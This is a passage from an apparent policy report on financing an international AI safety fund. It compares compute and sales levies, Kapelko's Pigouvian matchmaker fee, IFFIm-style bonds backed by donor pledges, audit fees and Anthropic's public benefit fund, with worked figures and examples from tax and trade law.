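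The global minimum tax handles a refusal better, at least on paper. Under rules that most of the world's governments negotiated through the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, large companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country. Suppose an American company earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. That country may collect the missing $100 million. If it does not, the company's home government may, and if neither does, the Undertaxed Profits Rule lets other countries where the company operates collect it.

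Those countries divide the $100 million according to their shares of the company's employees and of its buildings and equipment, weighted equally. If France has 30 percent of the employees and 50 percent of the buildings and equipment, it collects 40 percent, or $40 million. The calculation counts only countries that apply the backstop. If one drops out, the others collect its share, so the total stays at $100 million as long as the company operates in at least one country that still applies the backstop.

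The United States originally agreed to the minimum tax but never enacted it. In 2025 Congress considered a "revenge tax" on companies and investors from countries that applied such rules to American businesses. The G7 governments agreed in June to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the plan, which Grant Thornton describes as an exchange. In January 2026, the 147 members of the OECD's tax forum adopted the exemption, and only the United States qualified at the time, according to the accounting firm RSM. The official reason is that American law already taxes those groups robustly enough (Mayer Brown, 2026).

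The exemption covers the backstop and the home-country rule, but other countries can still top up the tax on profits that American companies earn within their borders. Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) notes that governments will review the arrangement by 2029. The backstop had hardly been tested, because a transitional rule had protected American companies' domestic profits through 2025.

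Digital services taxes show that a charge on business within a country's borders can also lead the United States to threaten tariffs. These taxes take a percentage of what large technology companies earn from users in the country. After France introduced a 3 percent tax in 2019, the United States threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent on French goods. France delayed collection for most of 2020, then resumed it. The tariffs never took effect. Britain kept its 2 percent tax in its 2025 trade deal with the United States.

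Canada gave in after President Trump broke off trade talks over its 3 percent tax on 27 June 2025. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, it announced that it would repeal the tax. About three-quarters of Canada's exports went to the United States, so it had much more to lose than Britain or France.

### Four answers for a compute levy

| Answer | Would it bind the United States and China? | Likely retaliation | Limits in trade law |
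|---|---|---|---|
| Start only above a set share of compute | No, unless they join | Little before the levy starts | None on the threshold itself |
| Collect where AI is sold | It would bind their companies, but only for sales in member countries | Tariffs, or orders not to pay | Foreign and domestic sellers need equal treatment |
| Give some benefits only to payers | No, but staying out would cost them something | Tariffs or export controls | Rules against export bans and discrimination, with a disputed security exception |
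| Let other states collect unpaid levies | It would reach companies with staff or assets in member countries | Special taxes on those countries' companies | Tax treaties and rules against discrimination |

An entry threshold protects willing countries from having to pay alone, but it can also let a country that refuses to join block the fund. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's compute and China 15 percent, so a threshold above 25 percent of that compute would give the United States a veto, and one above 85 percent would give China one too.

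The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once it covered 55 percent of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States, with 36 percent, refused to join in 2001, the treaty depended on Russia, with 17 percent. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the treaty took effect more than seven years after governments adopted it. An AI treaty could base its threshold on AI sales instead of compute. This would make it less dependent on the United States and China, because a far larger share of customers than of chips is outside those two countries.

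If a levy were collected where AI is sold, a company that refused to pay would risk losing its sales in member countries. At the 1.85 percent rate worked out for EUROCONTROL-style billing, a company with $5 billion of sales in those countries would owe $92.5 million. Most companies would pay that rather than risk the $5 billion, unless their own government forbade it.

From 2012, the EU required airlines to have emission permits for every flight to or from Europe, and its highest court upheld the rule. China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and the US Congress authorised the transport secretary to bar US airlines from taking part. The EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents but kept it for flights within Europe. As with the minimum tax, the part that survived covered activity within the participating countries. An AI levy should therefore charge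 companies for sales to customers in participating countries, rather than for training models elsewhere.

The levy would also have to treat foreign companies no worse than domestic ones. Under the WTO's agreement on services, a country that has opened a market must not favour its own suppliers there. A size threshold that included OpenAI but excluded every European developer would invite a complaint, as France's digital services tax did. Some countries have made further commitments, such as Malaysia's promise in a 2025 agreement with the United States not to introduce digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Even a well-designed levy would have limited legal protection, because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 and a government can impose tariffs long before a ruling.

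Members would find it hard to withhold the most valuable benefit, access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, from countries that don't pay. If the United States joined and China did not, members could refuse to sell China advanced chips, but the United States already restricts those sales. If the United States stayed out, the Netherlands could in theory stop exporting the machines that make the most advanced chips, since the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier. But it would risk a major industry and its relations with an ally over an American bill of about $750 million. WTO rules also generally forbid export bans. They allow security exceptions, but WTO panels rejected a broad American reading of them in 2022, and an unpaid research bill would be a weak case for one.

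Members could also tax imports from countries that stayed out. The economist William Nordhaus proposed such tariffs for climate policy in 2015, but WTO rules limit tariffs and require members to treat each other equally. More mildly, governments could buy AI only from companies that pay the levy. The United States belongs to the WTO's agreement on public procurement and China does not, so governments would have to apply the condition equally to at least American and domestic bidders. Access to joint research is the easiest benefit to restrict legally, but the United States would lose little without it.

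Backstop collection could in principle recover the largest sums. If an American company had 200,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and the US government did not charge for them, member countries could collect the $139 million themselves and divide it using the minimum tax formula. A Chinese company with no foreign offices would escape the charge. The larger problem is that member countries would be taxing activity in the United States, which the US government has just persuaded 147 jurisdictions to stop doing.

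A treaty might offer credit for comparable spending. If the United States spent $200 million on shared testing, members could subtract that from what American companies owed. This would be a better bargain than the exemption from the minimum tax, provided that someone independent chose the projects and published the results. Otherwise any national AI spending might qualify for the credit, and the fund would again have no reliable income from that country.

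### A fee that developers might choose to pay

A fund would not need to force AI companies to pay if they gained more from taking part than they paid. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, models an organisation that pairs rival developers for deals to share compute, data or technical results. The organisation charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on alignment research.

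The fee is "Pigouvian", after the economist Arthur Pigou, because it equals the harm the deal does to others. Cooperation speeds up AI development, which leaves less time for safety research. Kapelko builds on an earlier model in which fear of coming second can make companies release a system even though they expect it to do more harm than good. He calculates how quickly research funded by the fees could remove that danger.

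The scheme has four conditions:

- The fee is lower than the cost of arranging the deal without the matchmaker.
- It is also lower than the companies' joint gain from the deal.
- It equals the extra damage to be expected from faster development.
- A company that bypasses the matchmaker loses more from exclusion from future deals than it saves in fees.

The third condition gives this formula:

*fee = λ × e^(−λT) × D × 2(k − 1) ÷ μ*

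Here λ is how fast safety research progresses, T is the number of years of research before release, and D is the damage if the system fails. The deal multiplies the companies' value by k, and μ is the annual growth rate of that value.

Suppose two companies are worth $100 billion each and a deal raises their value by 1 percent, or $2 billion in total. If λ is 0.2, T is five years and μ is 50 percent, the deal brings release forward by about two weeks and raises the chance of failure by 0.3 percentage points. If a failure would cause $100 billion in damage, the fee is $294 million. The companies would still gain $1.7 billion, and the fees from four such deals a year would more than pay for the hypothetical fund.

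If a failure would cause $1 trillion in damage, the fee rises to $2.9 billion and the companies abandon the deal. A more profitable deal doesn't help, because the fee grows in proportion to the gain. With these numbers, no deal goes ahead once the possible damage exceeds about $680 billion. That may be good for safety, since such deals would do more harm than good, but the fund would collect nothing. Kapelko assumes that large companies' gains far exceed any reasonable fee, which is least likely to be true for the catastrophes that worry people most.

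He also assumes that developers can rarely make such deals without help, because they would have to find a suitable partner, protect their secrets and check that the other side kept its word. But his formal condition requires only that these costs exceed some fraction of the gain, which could leave direct deals profitable. Developers already make some deals without an intermediary. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million of Google's AI chips, although Google develops competing models.

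The threat of exclusion works only if companies expect many future deals. In the $294 million example, each company could save $147 million by bypassing the matchmaker once. If there is one deal a year and the company values each year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's, exclusion would cost it about $7.7 billion. If it expects the race to end soon and uses 10 percent instead, exclusion would cost it $95 million, which is less than it would save by cheating. The threat would be weakest near the end of a race, when a company might gain most from breaking the rules.

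Kapelko worries more about research that is meant to improve safety but also speeds up AI development. If too much of the money goes to such research, collecting more of it makes the race more dangerous. In the stricter version of his model, doubling the number of deals doubles the unwanted acceleration but shortens the time needed to make AI safe by less than a third. He would fund only projects whose results correlate only weakly with general measures of AI capability. He concedes that researchers still disagree about how to judge some kinds of safety work and have no standard way to estimate the damage or several other values in the formula.

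Government programmes in the United States and China could ignore the matchmaker. Kapelko argues that this matters less than it seems, because export controls and rivalry already keep the two countries from sharing AI research. He is probably right, but most of the remaining deals would be between American companies. He acknowledges that the US government could get them to ignore the matchmaker too, for example by protecting them from legal liability if they cooperate within a federal programme. The model therefore gives companies a reason to pay, but Kapelko leaves open how to stop the US government from blocking those payments.

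### Whether to start without the largest powers

Shipping is a good argument for starting early. The EU's own rules on ship emissions remain in force despite the IMO's delay, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The EU did not have to wait for the United States or Saudi Arabia, although German shipowners complain that European companies face stricter rules than their competitors, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). An AI fund that waited would lose its early years of research, which may be the most valuable.

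A smaller group could also charge American companies on their sales to customers in member countries. Suppose it started by raising the $500 million for testing, monitoring and scientific assessment. If its members accounted for 40 percent of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, a charge of 0.93 percent on those sales would be enough. Even at 20 percent, the rate would be 1.85 percent. American companies would be paying for a body in which their government had no vote, which would give the US government a reason to negotiate.

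But money alone might not buy the most important work. Evaluators need access to models before release, and a developer or its government could refuse it, so even a fully staffed fund might never see the model that most worried its testers. Starting the fund before the United States joins might also make free riding permanent, because the country would have less to gain from joining once it could use the fund's published methods.

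Retaliation could easily cost more than the levy raised. A 5 percent American tariff on $50 billion of members' exports would come to $2.5 billion a year, two and a half times the fund's full budget. American buyers would bear some of that, but the exporters would still press their governments to give in. The members most dependent on trade with the United States would probably waver first. Even the EU had trouble staying united over the shipping charge, when Cyprus, Greece and Malta threatened to vote against it or abstain.

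These are stronger reasons to delay a levy on foreign companies than to delay the fund itself. Stanciuc counts 21 countries behind the September call for control of frontier AI. If they split the $500 million equally, each would pay about $24 million a year from its own budget. The US government would then have no charge on American companies to retaliate against. The treaty could include a levy on AI sales that members would start collecting only once countries with, say, 40 percent of the world's AI sales had joined. Until then, the fund would depend on annual appropriations, and its evaluators would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

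## Borrowing against future income

Frontloading, or borrowing against future contributions, works only if members promise the money in a form that lenders accept. Its main attraction for AI safety is that it makes money available sooner. In Gan's model, research does more good the earlier it comes, but governments find it easier to promise $1 billion a year for ten years than to hand over several billion at once. Some costs also fall at the beginning. If a secure testing site with its own chips cost $2 billion, the hypothetical fund would have to save two years' income to open it without borrowing.

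Borrowing brings forward money that the fund would have received anyway, and interest reduces the total. The fund also has to pay its lenders on time even when its members pay late.

### What lenders want to know

Investors already lend large sums to AI projects, and their terms show what they look for. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google's TPU chips for Anthropic. A company created for the deal borrows the money, owns the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. Lenders to a safety fund would have the same five questions:

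- **Who owes the money?** Anthropic has signed a five-year lease. A fund would need signed agreements with governments, because an ordinary pledge gives a lender nothing to claim.
- **Is the duty to pay unconditional?** A payment that depends on a future vote is worth less to a lender than one that does not.
- **How creditworthy are the payers?** Anthropic has grown quickly but has only a short record of steady income. Broadcom, which profits when more of these systems are installed, has therefore agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt.
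- **Which creditors come first?** Investors who hold that $30 billion get their money back before those who hold the other $4.5 billion.
- **What cash or property is at hand?** If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the sale of the chips. They release the loan in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so that the debt never gets far ahead of the collateral.

Most of the investors with Broadcom's support receive 5.75 percent interest. Those who lack it and are repaid last receive 8.5 percent. A fund that could spend $700 million a year on repayments for ten years could borrow about $5.2 billion at 5.75 percent but only about $4.6 billion at 8.5 percent.

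A safety fund would have much less to offer as security. Lenders can sell a used chip, but not a published method for detecting deception in an AI model. They would have to rely almost entirely on the governments behind the fund, as buyers of vaccine bonds do.

### How vaccine bonds work

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) is a British charity that raises money for Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccination in poor countries. Nine governments were its original donors, and Brazil and Canada joined later. IFFIm's *Investor Presentation* (2020) calls it the only aid-financing body in history with legally binding commitments of up to 20 years from donors. IFFIm's *Base Prospectus 2025* (2025), which tells investors what they are buying, explains how the money moves:

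1. A government signs a grant agreement with Gavi that lists the date and amount of every payment, often over 10 to 20 years.
2. Gavi transfers its right to these payments to IFFIm, and the government pays IFFIm directly.
3. Gavi asks IFFIm to finance a vaccination programme. IFFIm has no employees, so the World Bank, as its treasury manager, works out whether it can afford the programme.
4. Each quarter, the World Bank compares what IFFIm has to pay with the cash it has or expects. It raises the difference, mainly by selling IFFIm's bonds to investors.
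5. IFFIm transfers the money to Gavi, which spends it on vaccines and health services.
6. As the governments' payments arrive, IFFIm uses them to pay interest and repay the bondholders.

By selling bonds, IFFIm provided about $525 million for Gavi's programmes in 2006, when donors were due to pay less than $25 million. Under its first two agreements, Britain owed £9.4 million in 2007 and £140 million in 2021, so without borrowing, most of its money would have come many years later. The United Nations credits the bonds with nearly doubling Gavi's funding in the first five years it used them.

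By mid-2025, IFFIm had transferred $6.2 billion to Gavi's programmes. It had raised $10.3 billion from investors, but some of that presumably replaced older bonds as they came due. IFFIm estimates that Gavi immunised 154 million children because of frontloading, but this figure is less certain than the financial ones because it depends on what Gavi would have done without the bonds.

The interest IFFIm pays depends heavily on when it borrows. On a three-year, $500 million bond sold in November 2020, it paid 0.375 percent, or $1.9 million a year. On a bond of the same size and length sold two years later, it paid 4.75 percent, or nearly $24 million a year. Many of IFFIm's bonds run for about three years, but some donors will still be paying in the 2030s, so it has to sell new bonds to repay old ones at whatever interest rate applies then. IFFIm limits this risk with swaps, which are contracts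 in which two parties exchange one kind of interest or currency payment for another.

An AI fund would probably pay more interest at first than the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm). IFFIm has repaid bonds for almost two decades, and EU rules let banks hold its bonds without setting aside capital against losses on them. A new fund would have no repayment record and could not count on the same treatment.

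### What protects the bondholders

IFFIm's donors do not promise to pay the full amount in all circumstances. Their agreements list 71 countries, each with a weight. Most count for 1 percent, and seven large ones, including India, Nigeria and Pakistan, count for 5 percent each. If a listed country falls at least six months behind on its debts to the International Monetary Fund, every donor's next payment shrinks:

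*reduction = payment due × combined weight of the countries in arrears*

If Pakistan and Zambia were both that far behind, a donor that owed £50 million would pay 6 percent less, or £47 million. Later payments would return to the full amount once the countries caught up. No listed country was that far behind in July 2025, and Sudan had been the last to catch up, in 2021. Some newer agreements with Norway, Italy and Spain let the donor pay in full anyway.

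Several donors also need an annual vote or approval before they pay. Britain relies on its yearly Appropriation Act, and Australia's parliament has to appropriate each payment. According to IFFIm, these steps do not weaken the governments' legal duty to pay. The possible exception is Canada, whose law may excuse the government from paying if parliament does not appropriate the money. The World Bank has allowed for this in calculating how much IFFIm can borrow.

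That calculation uses a gearing ratio, which compares IFFIm's debt with the income that will repay it:

*gearing ratio = (debt − cash) ÷ present value of donors' future payments*

Present value is what a future payment is worth today, after allowing for the interest that money could earn in the meantime. IFFIm's board sets a maximum ratio on the World Bank's advice, and IFFIm may not approve programmes that would take it over the limit. It also keeps enough cash to cover its debt payments for the next 12 months. If the ratio stays above 100 percent for 150 days, or IFFIm is 90 days late with a payment, bondholders can give it notice of default. If IFFIm has not fixed the problem 30 days after the notice, they can demand immediate repayment in full.

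But bondholders can't sue the donors. They have a claim only on what IFFIm owns, and if that is too little, they share the loss. In return, the donors must keep paying IFFIm until it has cleared all its debts, even if they stop transfers to Gavi, for example because it falls far short of its immunisation goals. A research fund would need a similar clause, so that its members could end a programme that produced nothing useful but would still have to repay what the fund had borrowed.

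Credit ratings, the grades that agencies give borrowers, are harder for IFFIm to control. All three large agencies gave it their top grade, AAA, when it began. They lowered it after some of its donors lost their own top ratings, and by August 2025 it had AA from S&P, Aa1 from Moody's and AA− from Fitch. IFFIm can normally approve new programmes only while at least two of the three rate it AA or better. Fitch's rating was already below that level, so if S&P had lowered its rating by one step, IFFIm would have had to stop approving programmes unless its donors accepted a lower standard. An AI fund with the same rule could lose its ability to frontload even if every member paid on time.

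### How much the AI fund could borrow

Suppose governments sign binding agreements to pay the hypothetical AI fund $1 billion at the end of each year for ten years. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the present value is:

*$1 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.04^10) ÷ 0.04 = $8.1 billion*

If the fund limited its debt to 70 percent of that, it could borrow about $5.7 billion. Repaying the loan in equal instalments over ten years would cost $700 million a year.

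Now suppose a government responsible for 40 percent of the contributions stops paying soon after the fund has spent the loan. The remaining payments are worth $4.9 billion, less than the debt, so the gearing ratio rises to 117 percent. Under IFFIm's rules, bondholders could demand immediate repayment if this lasted 150 days, even if the fund had never missed a payment to them. The fund would also owe its lenders $700 million a year while receiving only $600 million.

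If the fund had kept $700 million of the loan in cash, as IFFIm's liquidity rule would require, its net debt would be about $5.0 billion, which is still slightly too high. The cash could cover the annual gap for seven years, but only if the bondholders agreed to wait. Losing the same payer in year five would also produce a ratio of 117 percent, because the debt and the value of the remaining contributions would shrink at the same pace.

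The fund could prevent this by borrowing less or relying less on one government. With a 60 percent limit, it would borrow $4.9 billion and could just survive the loss of a member that paid 40 percent. With the 70 percent limit, it could survive the loss of a member that paid no more than 30 percent, the most the United States would pay under the nuclear convention's formula.

The 21 countries that called for control of frontier AI would be a safer group in this respect. If they split $500 million a year equally for ten years, their payments would be worth about $4.1 billion today, and capping debt at 70 percent of that value would allow $2.8 billion of borrowing. Seven of them would have to stop paying before the debt exceeded the value of the remaining payments. Lenders would still look at each country's credit rating, and the fund could borrow more cheaply against some countries' payments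 than others.

If members wanted the fund to borrow, they would have to do without a hold-back clause like the GEF's, because one member's default could then stop most of the income lenders were counting on.

### Why development banks can borrow more easily

Development banks borrow against callable capital, which their members have promised to provide if the bank cannot pay its lenders. Members pay in a small part of their subscribed capital, and the rest is callable. Around 2021, 189 countries had subscribed $298 billion to the World Bank's main lending arm, including both paid-in and callable capital. The United States had the largest share, at 16.7 percent. The lending arm's loans and guarantees may not exceed its subscribed capital, reserves and surplus combined.

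This gives lenders a lot of protection, and some banks use only part of what their rules allow. The New Development Bank's *Annex I Comparison tables MDBs Comparison report 2025* (2025) lists the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as using 30.3 percent of its limit. It also lists AAA ratings for the Nordic Investment Bank and the Islamic Development Bank, a grade that IFFIm has lost.

Callable capital works because members expect never to pay it. A development bank lends for projects such as roads and power stations, and its borrowers repay with interest. A safety fund that gives grants to researchers gets nothing back. If its members promised $4 billion of callable capital and it borrowed and spent that sum, it would eventually have to call all of it and would need more to cover the interest. Governments that had thought of their promise as a guarantee would have to pay, and some would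 probably dispute the bill.

The arrangement might suit a computing centre that rented chip time to companies and public laboratories. If rents covered the loan payments in normal years, members would have to pay only when customers were scarce. For research and testing that earn nothing, a schedule of binding contributions shows more clearly who will pay and when.

### Borrowing against a levy

With contributions from governments, lenders know how much each member owes. A levy's income depends on the market as well as the law, so they would check how far it could fall before the fund was unable to pay them. The usual measure is the debt service coverage ratio:

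*coverage ratio = income available for debt payments in a year ÷ interest and principal due that year*

At a ratio of 1, all available income goes to lenders, while at 2, income could fall by half before the fund missed a payment. Suppose a compute levy raises $1 billion a year and lenders are paid first. The table compares debt payments of $700 million a year, as in the earlier example, with payments of $500 million, which would support a loan of about $4.1 billion.

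| What happens to the levy | Yearly income | Coverage with $700 million due | Coverage with $500 million due |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It raises what the fund expects | $1 billion | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Capital spending falls back to its 2025 level | $566 million | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Income falls 60%, as Europe's flight charges did in 2020 | $400 million | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Better chips erode a fixed charge for six years | $479 million | 0.68 | 0.96 |
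| Governments repeal the levy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chip example assumes a fixed charge for each chip-hour. If the average chip does 30 percent more work every year but demand for computing grows by only 15 percent, customers need about 12 percent fewer chip-hours each year. Demand has recently grown much faster than that, but the fund must be able to repay a ten-year loan even if the trend changes. A new type of chip that fell outside the law's definition could reduce income more suddenly.

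The fund could protect itself against both a slump and better chips if it had the right to reset its rate, as the oil pollution funds do. It could then promise lenders to keep the rate high enough to bring in, say, twice each year's debt payments. It would also need enough cash to get through any delay in raising the rate.

Repeal is harder to insure against. If governments ended the levy after four years, the fund with payments of $500 million would still owe about $2.6 billion. A treaty could draw on IFFIm's agreements and require members to keep the levy until the fund had repaid its bonds. If a member's legislature repealed the levy earlier, its government would have to pay its share of the remaining debt from its own budget.

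Most existing levies would not support a long loan. Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity is due to end in June 2028, so a bond backed by it alone would have to mature in less than two years to be safe. France could stop passing on its ticket tax to Unitaid at any time, so a lender could not rely on that revenue. The oil funds and EUROCONTROL would be better models, because their treaties give them claims on named companies and airlines.

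It also matters whether the fund pays its lenders or its evaluators first. If the AI fund had to pay $500 million for testing, monitoring and scientific assessment before paying its lenders, only $500 million of the levy would be available for debt. To keep a coverage ratio of 2, it could owe no more than $250 million a year, which would support a loan of about $2 billion. Lenders would prefer to be paid first, but paying them first would put the fund's most urgent work at risk whenever the levy raised less than expected.

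### The proposal for AI development bonds

In July 2025, the United Nations suggested "AI development bonds" modeled on IFFIm. The proceeds could go to the proposed Global Fund for AI or to a separate body with the same purpose, so they would not directly pay for safety research.

The proposal leaves out terms that a lender would need: which governments would repay the bonds, how much could be borrowed and what would happen if a donor stopped paying. Elsewhere in the report, the UN notes that other AI financing announcements have failed to identify where their money will come from, and its own bond proposal has the same weakness.

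The UN's preference for voluntary funding need not rule out bonds backed by binding pledges. IFFIm's donors were free to decide whether to join, but were bound to pay once they signed. Raising $3 billion, the top of the range the UN proposes for its fund, would take payments of about $370 million a year for ten years at 4 percent interest. Four governments pledging $93 million a year each would be enough, though lenders would want more governments to sign so that the bonds depended less on any one of them.

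The UN recommends the bonds particularly for data centres, which need a lot of money upfront. Power lines and buildings can last for decades, but AI chips become outdated much sooner. If donors took 15 years to pay for chips that were useful for five, they would still be paying for the first set when the country needed its third or fourth. The investors who financed Anthropic's chips avoided most of this problem by matching the debt to a five-year lease.

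The data centres could not easily repay the bonds themselves either. The UN acknowledges that returns in countries with little AI capacity are usually too low to attract enough private investment, so donors would have to bear most of the cost. It also suggests releasing money to countries as they reach agreed milestones. That could improve how they spend it, as long as the donors' payments to the bondholders did not depend on the same milestones. Otherwise, a delayed data centre in one country could mean that the bondholders were not paid in full.

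A safety fund could use the same structure for testing sites and research. Its donors would be easier to identify, because governments that already finance their own AI security institutes have an interest in the results. These governments would first have to agree on who owes what, and the UN's proposal does little to settle that.

### When early money is worth the interest

The most obvious objection to borrowing is the cost. On the $5.7 billion loan, the hypothetical fund would pay about $1.3 billion in interest over ten years, more than its annual budget. If a government can borrow at a lower rate than the fund, it could save some of this interest by borrowing the money itself and making one large payment. But many governments would find that harder to get through their legislatures than a promise to pay in instalments.

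At 4 percent interest, $100 million borrowed today costs $122 million to repay in five years. Borrowing for early research is worthwhile if $100 million spent now does more good than $122 million spent then. Research that many later projects can build on may well meet this condition. Research that mainly consumes computing power is less likely to, because the same computation will probably become cheaper. If its price halved in five years, $122 million would buy as much computation then as $243 million does today.

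The field may also be unable to use so much money quickly. A loan of $5.7 billion is more than 150 times the Alignment Project's first round of grants. A limited number of researchers can do the work well, so a sudden increase in funding could raise their salaries more than their output. Releasing the loan in stages, as the lenders to Anthropic's chip project do, would limit waste and save interest on money that nobody was ready to spend.

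Borrowing also commits later governments to decisions they did not make. After spending the $5.7 billion, the fund would have $300 million a year left, $200 million less than testing, monitoring and assessment cost. It would have paid for early research but would lack the money to test models released later. Future members could raise their contributions, but they might reasonably object to paying twice.

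Some of the appeal for finance ministries depends on accounting. If a country promises $400 million a year for ten years and its statisticians count each payment in the year it is due, the promise adds little to today's public debt. If they count the whole commitment at once, it immediately adds about $3.2 billion, and the government loses the accounting advantage over paying cash upfront. IFFIm's donors included an escape clause for this risk. If the accounting treatment of a donor's commitment gets materially worse, all parties must negotiate a new arrangement. If the talks fail, donors that provide three-quarters of the money can shut down new operations, but they must keep paying until IFFIm has repaid its debts.

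Safety research need not earn revenue for a fund to borrow against donors' pledges. Vaccination programmes earn no revenue for IFFIm, but investors buy its bonds because governments have promised it the money to repay them. Donors would take a greater risk with safety research. They know roughly what a vaccine costs and how well it works, whereas a safety project may find nothing useful and still leave them with ten years of payments.

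For these reasons, the AI fund should borrow far less than lenders would allow. Suppose its members wanted to guarantee funding for testing, monitoring and assessment even if they lost the 40 percent payer. The fund would then have $600 million a year and need $500 million for that work, leaving $100 million a year to repay lenders. At 4 percent over ten years, that would support a loan of about $810 million, a seventh of what the 70 percent limit permits. The loan could pay for several years of additional research grants at the start or for a testing site, though not one that costs $2 billion.

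The fund could also arrange the right to borrow in advance and use it only in an emergency. IFFIm sent Gavi nothing in 2014 and 2015. When Covid made vaccines urgent, IFFIm's donors agreed in March 2021 to let it approve more programmes. It sold a $750 million bond the next month and transferred $1.2 billion to Gavi that year, three times as much as in 2020. It could act so quickly because it already had binding agreements, credit ratings and a treasury manager. If a serious AI incident required an extra $400 million of testing, a fund with the same preparations could borrow the money and repay about $90 million a year for five years.

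## Fees, company gifts, endowments and cash reserves

A safety fund would depend less on governments and lenders if it could earn its own money or live off savings. The most obvious customers and donors are AI companies, but they also make the products that the fund has to test.

### Charging for audits

Curl proposes compulsory audits for about 45 AI companies, at $200,000 each. These would bring in about $9 million a year, enough for just over three days of the hypothetical fund's work.

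Even that overstates the gain, because the fee has to pay for the audit. If each audit cost $180,000 in staff time and computing, the fund would have $900,000 a year left for everything else.

Larger fees are possible. Curl notes that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's financial reporting rules. If 45 AI companies each paid that much, the fund would collect $99 million. To cover its $300 million testing budget, it would need an average of $6.7 million from each. OpenAI could easily afford that, but many smaller developers could not.

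The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) does better, with 20.9 percent of its 2024 budget coming from cost recovery, which includes publication sales and fees for radiocommunication filings. The same share would give the AI fund $209 million, or about $4.6 million from each of the 45 companies. But the ITU has many more customers, and governments that want international recognition for a satellite's radio frequencies have no other registry to use. An AI fund would be in a similar position only if governments required its certificate before a model's release.

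Selling publications would suit a safety fund less well. Curl reports that the standards body ISO received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on standards that its members sold. But if a safety fund charged for its test methods, some developers would not use them.

Fees also give an assessor a reason to please the companies it assesses. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they expected a better rating elsewhere. A law requiring every developer to use the same fund would prevent such switching, though a large developer could still lobby governments to cut the fee. The fund could protect its evaluators from such pressure by setting fees several years ahead, collecting them before each test and charging the same whatever the result.

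An annual fee would also be safer than a fee per model. If the fund charged $10 million for each of 20 models a year, advising developers to postpone five releases would cost it $50 million, even if the advice were good.

### What companies have offered to give

The United Nations suggests that large platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of "relevant technology transactions" to its Global Fund for AI, an amount it expects customers and shareholders would hardly notice. Raising $1 billion a year would require $2 trillion to $10 trillion of such transactions. A company could reduce its contribution by defining "relevant" narrowly, for example by counting cloud services but not advertising. The UN compares the idea to universal service funds, which help pay for telephone and internet access, but national laws usually require telecommunications companies to pay into those funds.

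Anthropic has made a far larger commitment. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) puts the stake at about 847 million shares. The shares began trading in November, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, which made the stake worth about $75 billion. If the Public Benefit Fund spent 4 percent of that a year, it could pay for the hypothetical AI fund three times over.

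So far, Anthropic has described other uses for the money, including large donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It will keep its own safety research inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Anthropic rules out only lobbying and political giving, so it could still give to a shared safety fund, but its plans don't commit it to doing so.

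Anthropic also controls the money. It wholly owns the limited liability company that is to hold the shares, so whoever controls Anthropic ultimately controls the fund. Zinner explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three. Existing trustees choose new ones, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as financially disinterested. If someone outside the company's mission acquired the trust's special shares, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

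As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty gives the company some protection from investors who want only profit. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, but the people it is supposed to benefit cannot, so it gives an outside safety fund no claim.

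Press reports from late November disagree about whether Anthropic has transferred the shares to the fund. Pollard (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company "plans to dedicate" them, while UA.News reported in *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* that the fund had received them. Even after a transfer, a subsidiary that Anthropic owns would hold the shares. The fund would then need to raise cash by selling shares or perhaps from future dividends, according to a finance professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

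Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares to its public benefit fund each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a baseline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported in October that the company had not disclosed the baseline. UA.News later put the first threshold at $124.50 a share, 50 percent above the $83 offer price. At that price, a 7 percent stake would be worth about $148 billion, more than twice what 5 percent was worth at the offer price. But the board doesn't have to add the shares, so nobody could budget for them.

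Anthropic's employees may be a more likely source of safety money. They have pledged shares to charities of their choice, and the company promised to add three shares for each share given by longer-serving employees and one for each share given by newer employees. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, puts the pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, and expects much of the money to go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for the match, but will contribute them only when employees donate their own. If a longer-serving employee dropped a $1 million pledge, charities would lose $4 million, including the $3 million match. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

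### Turning a promise into property

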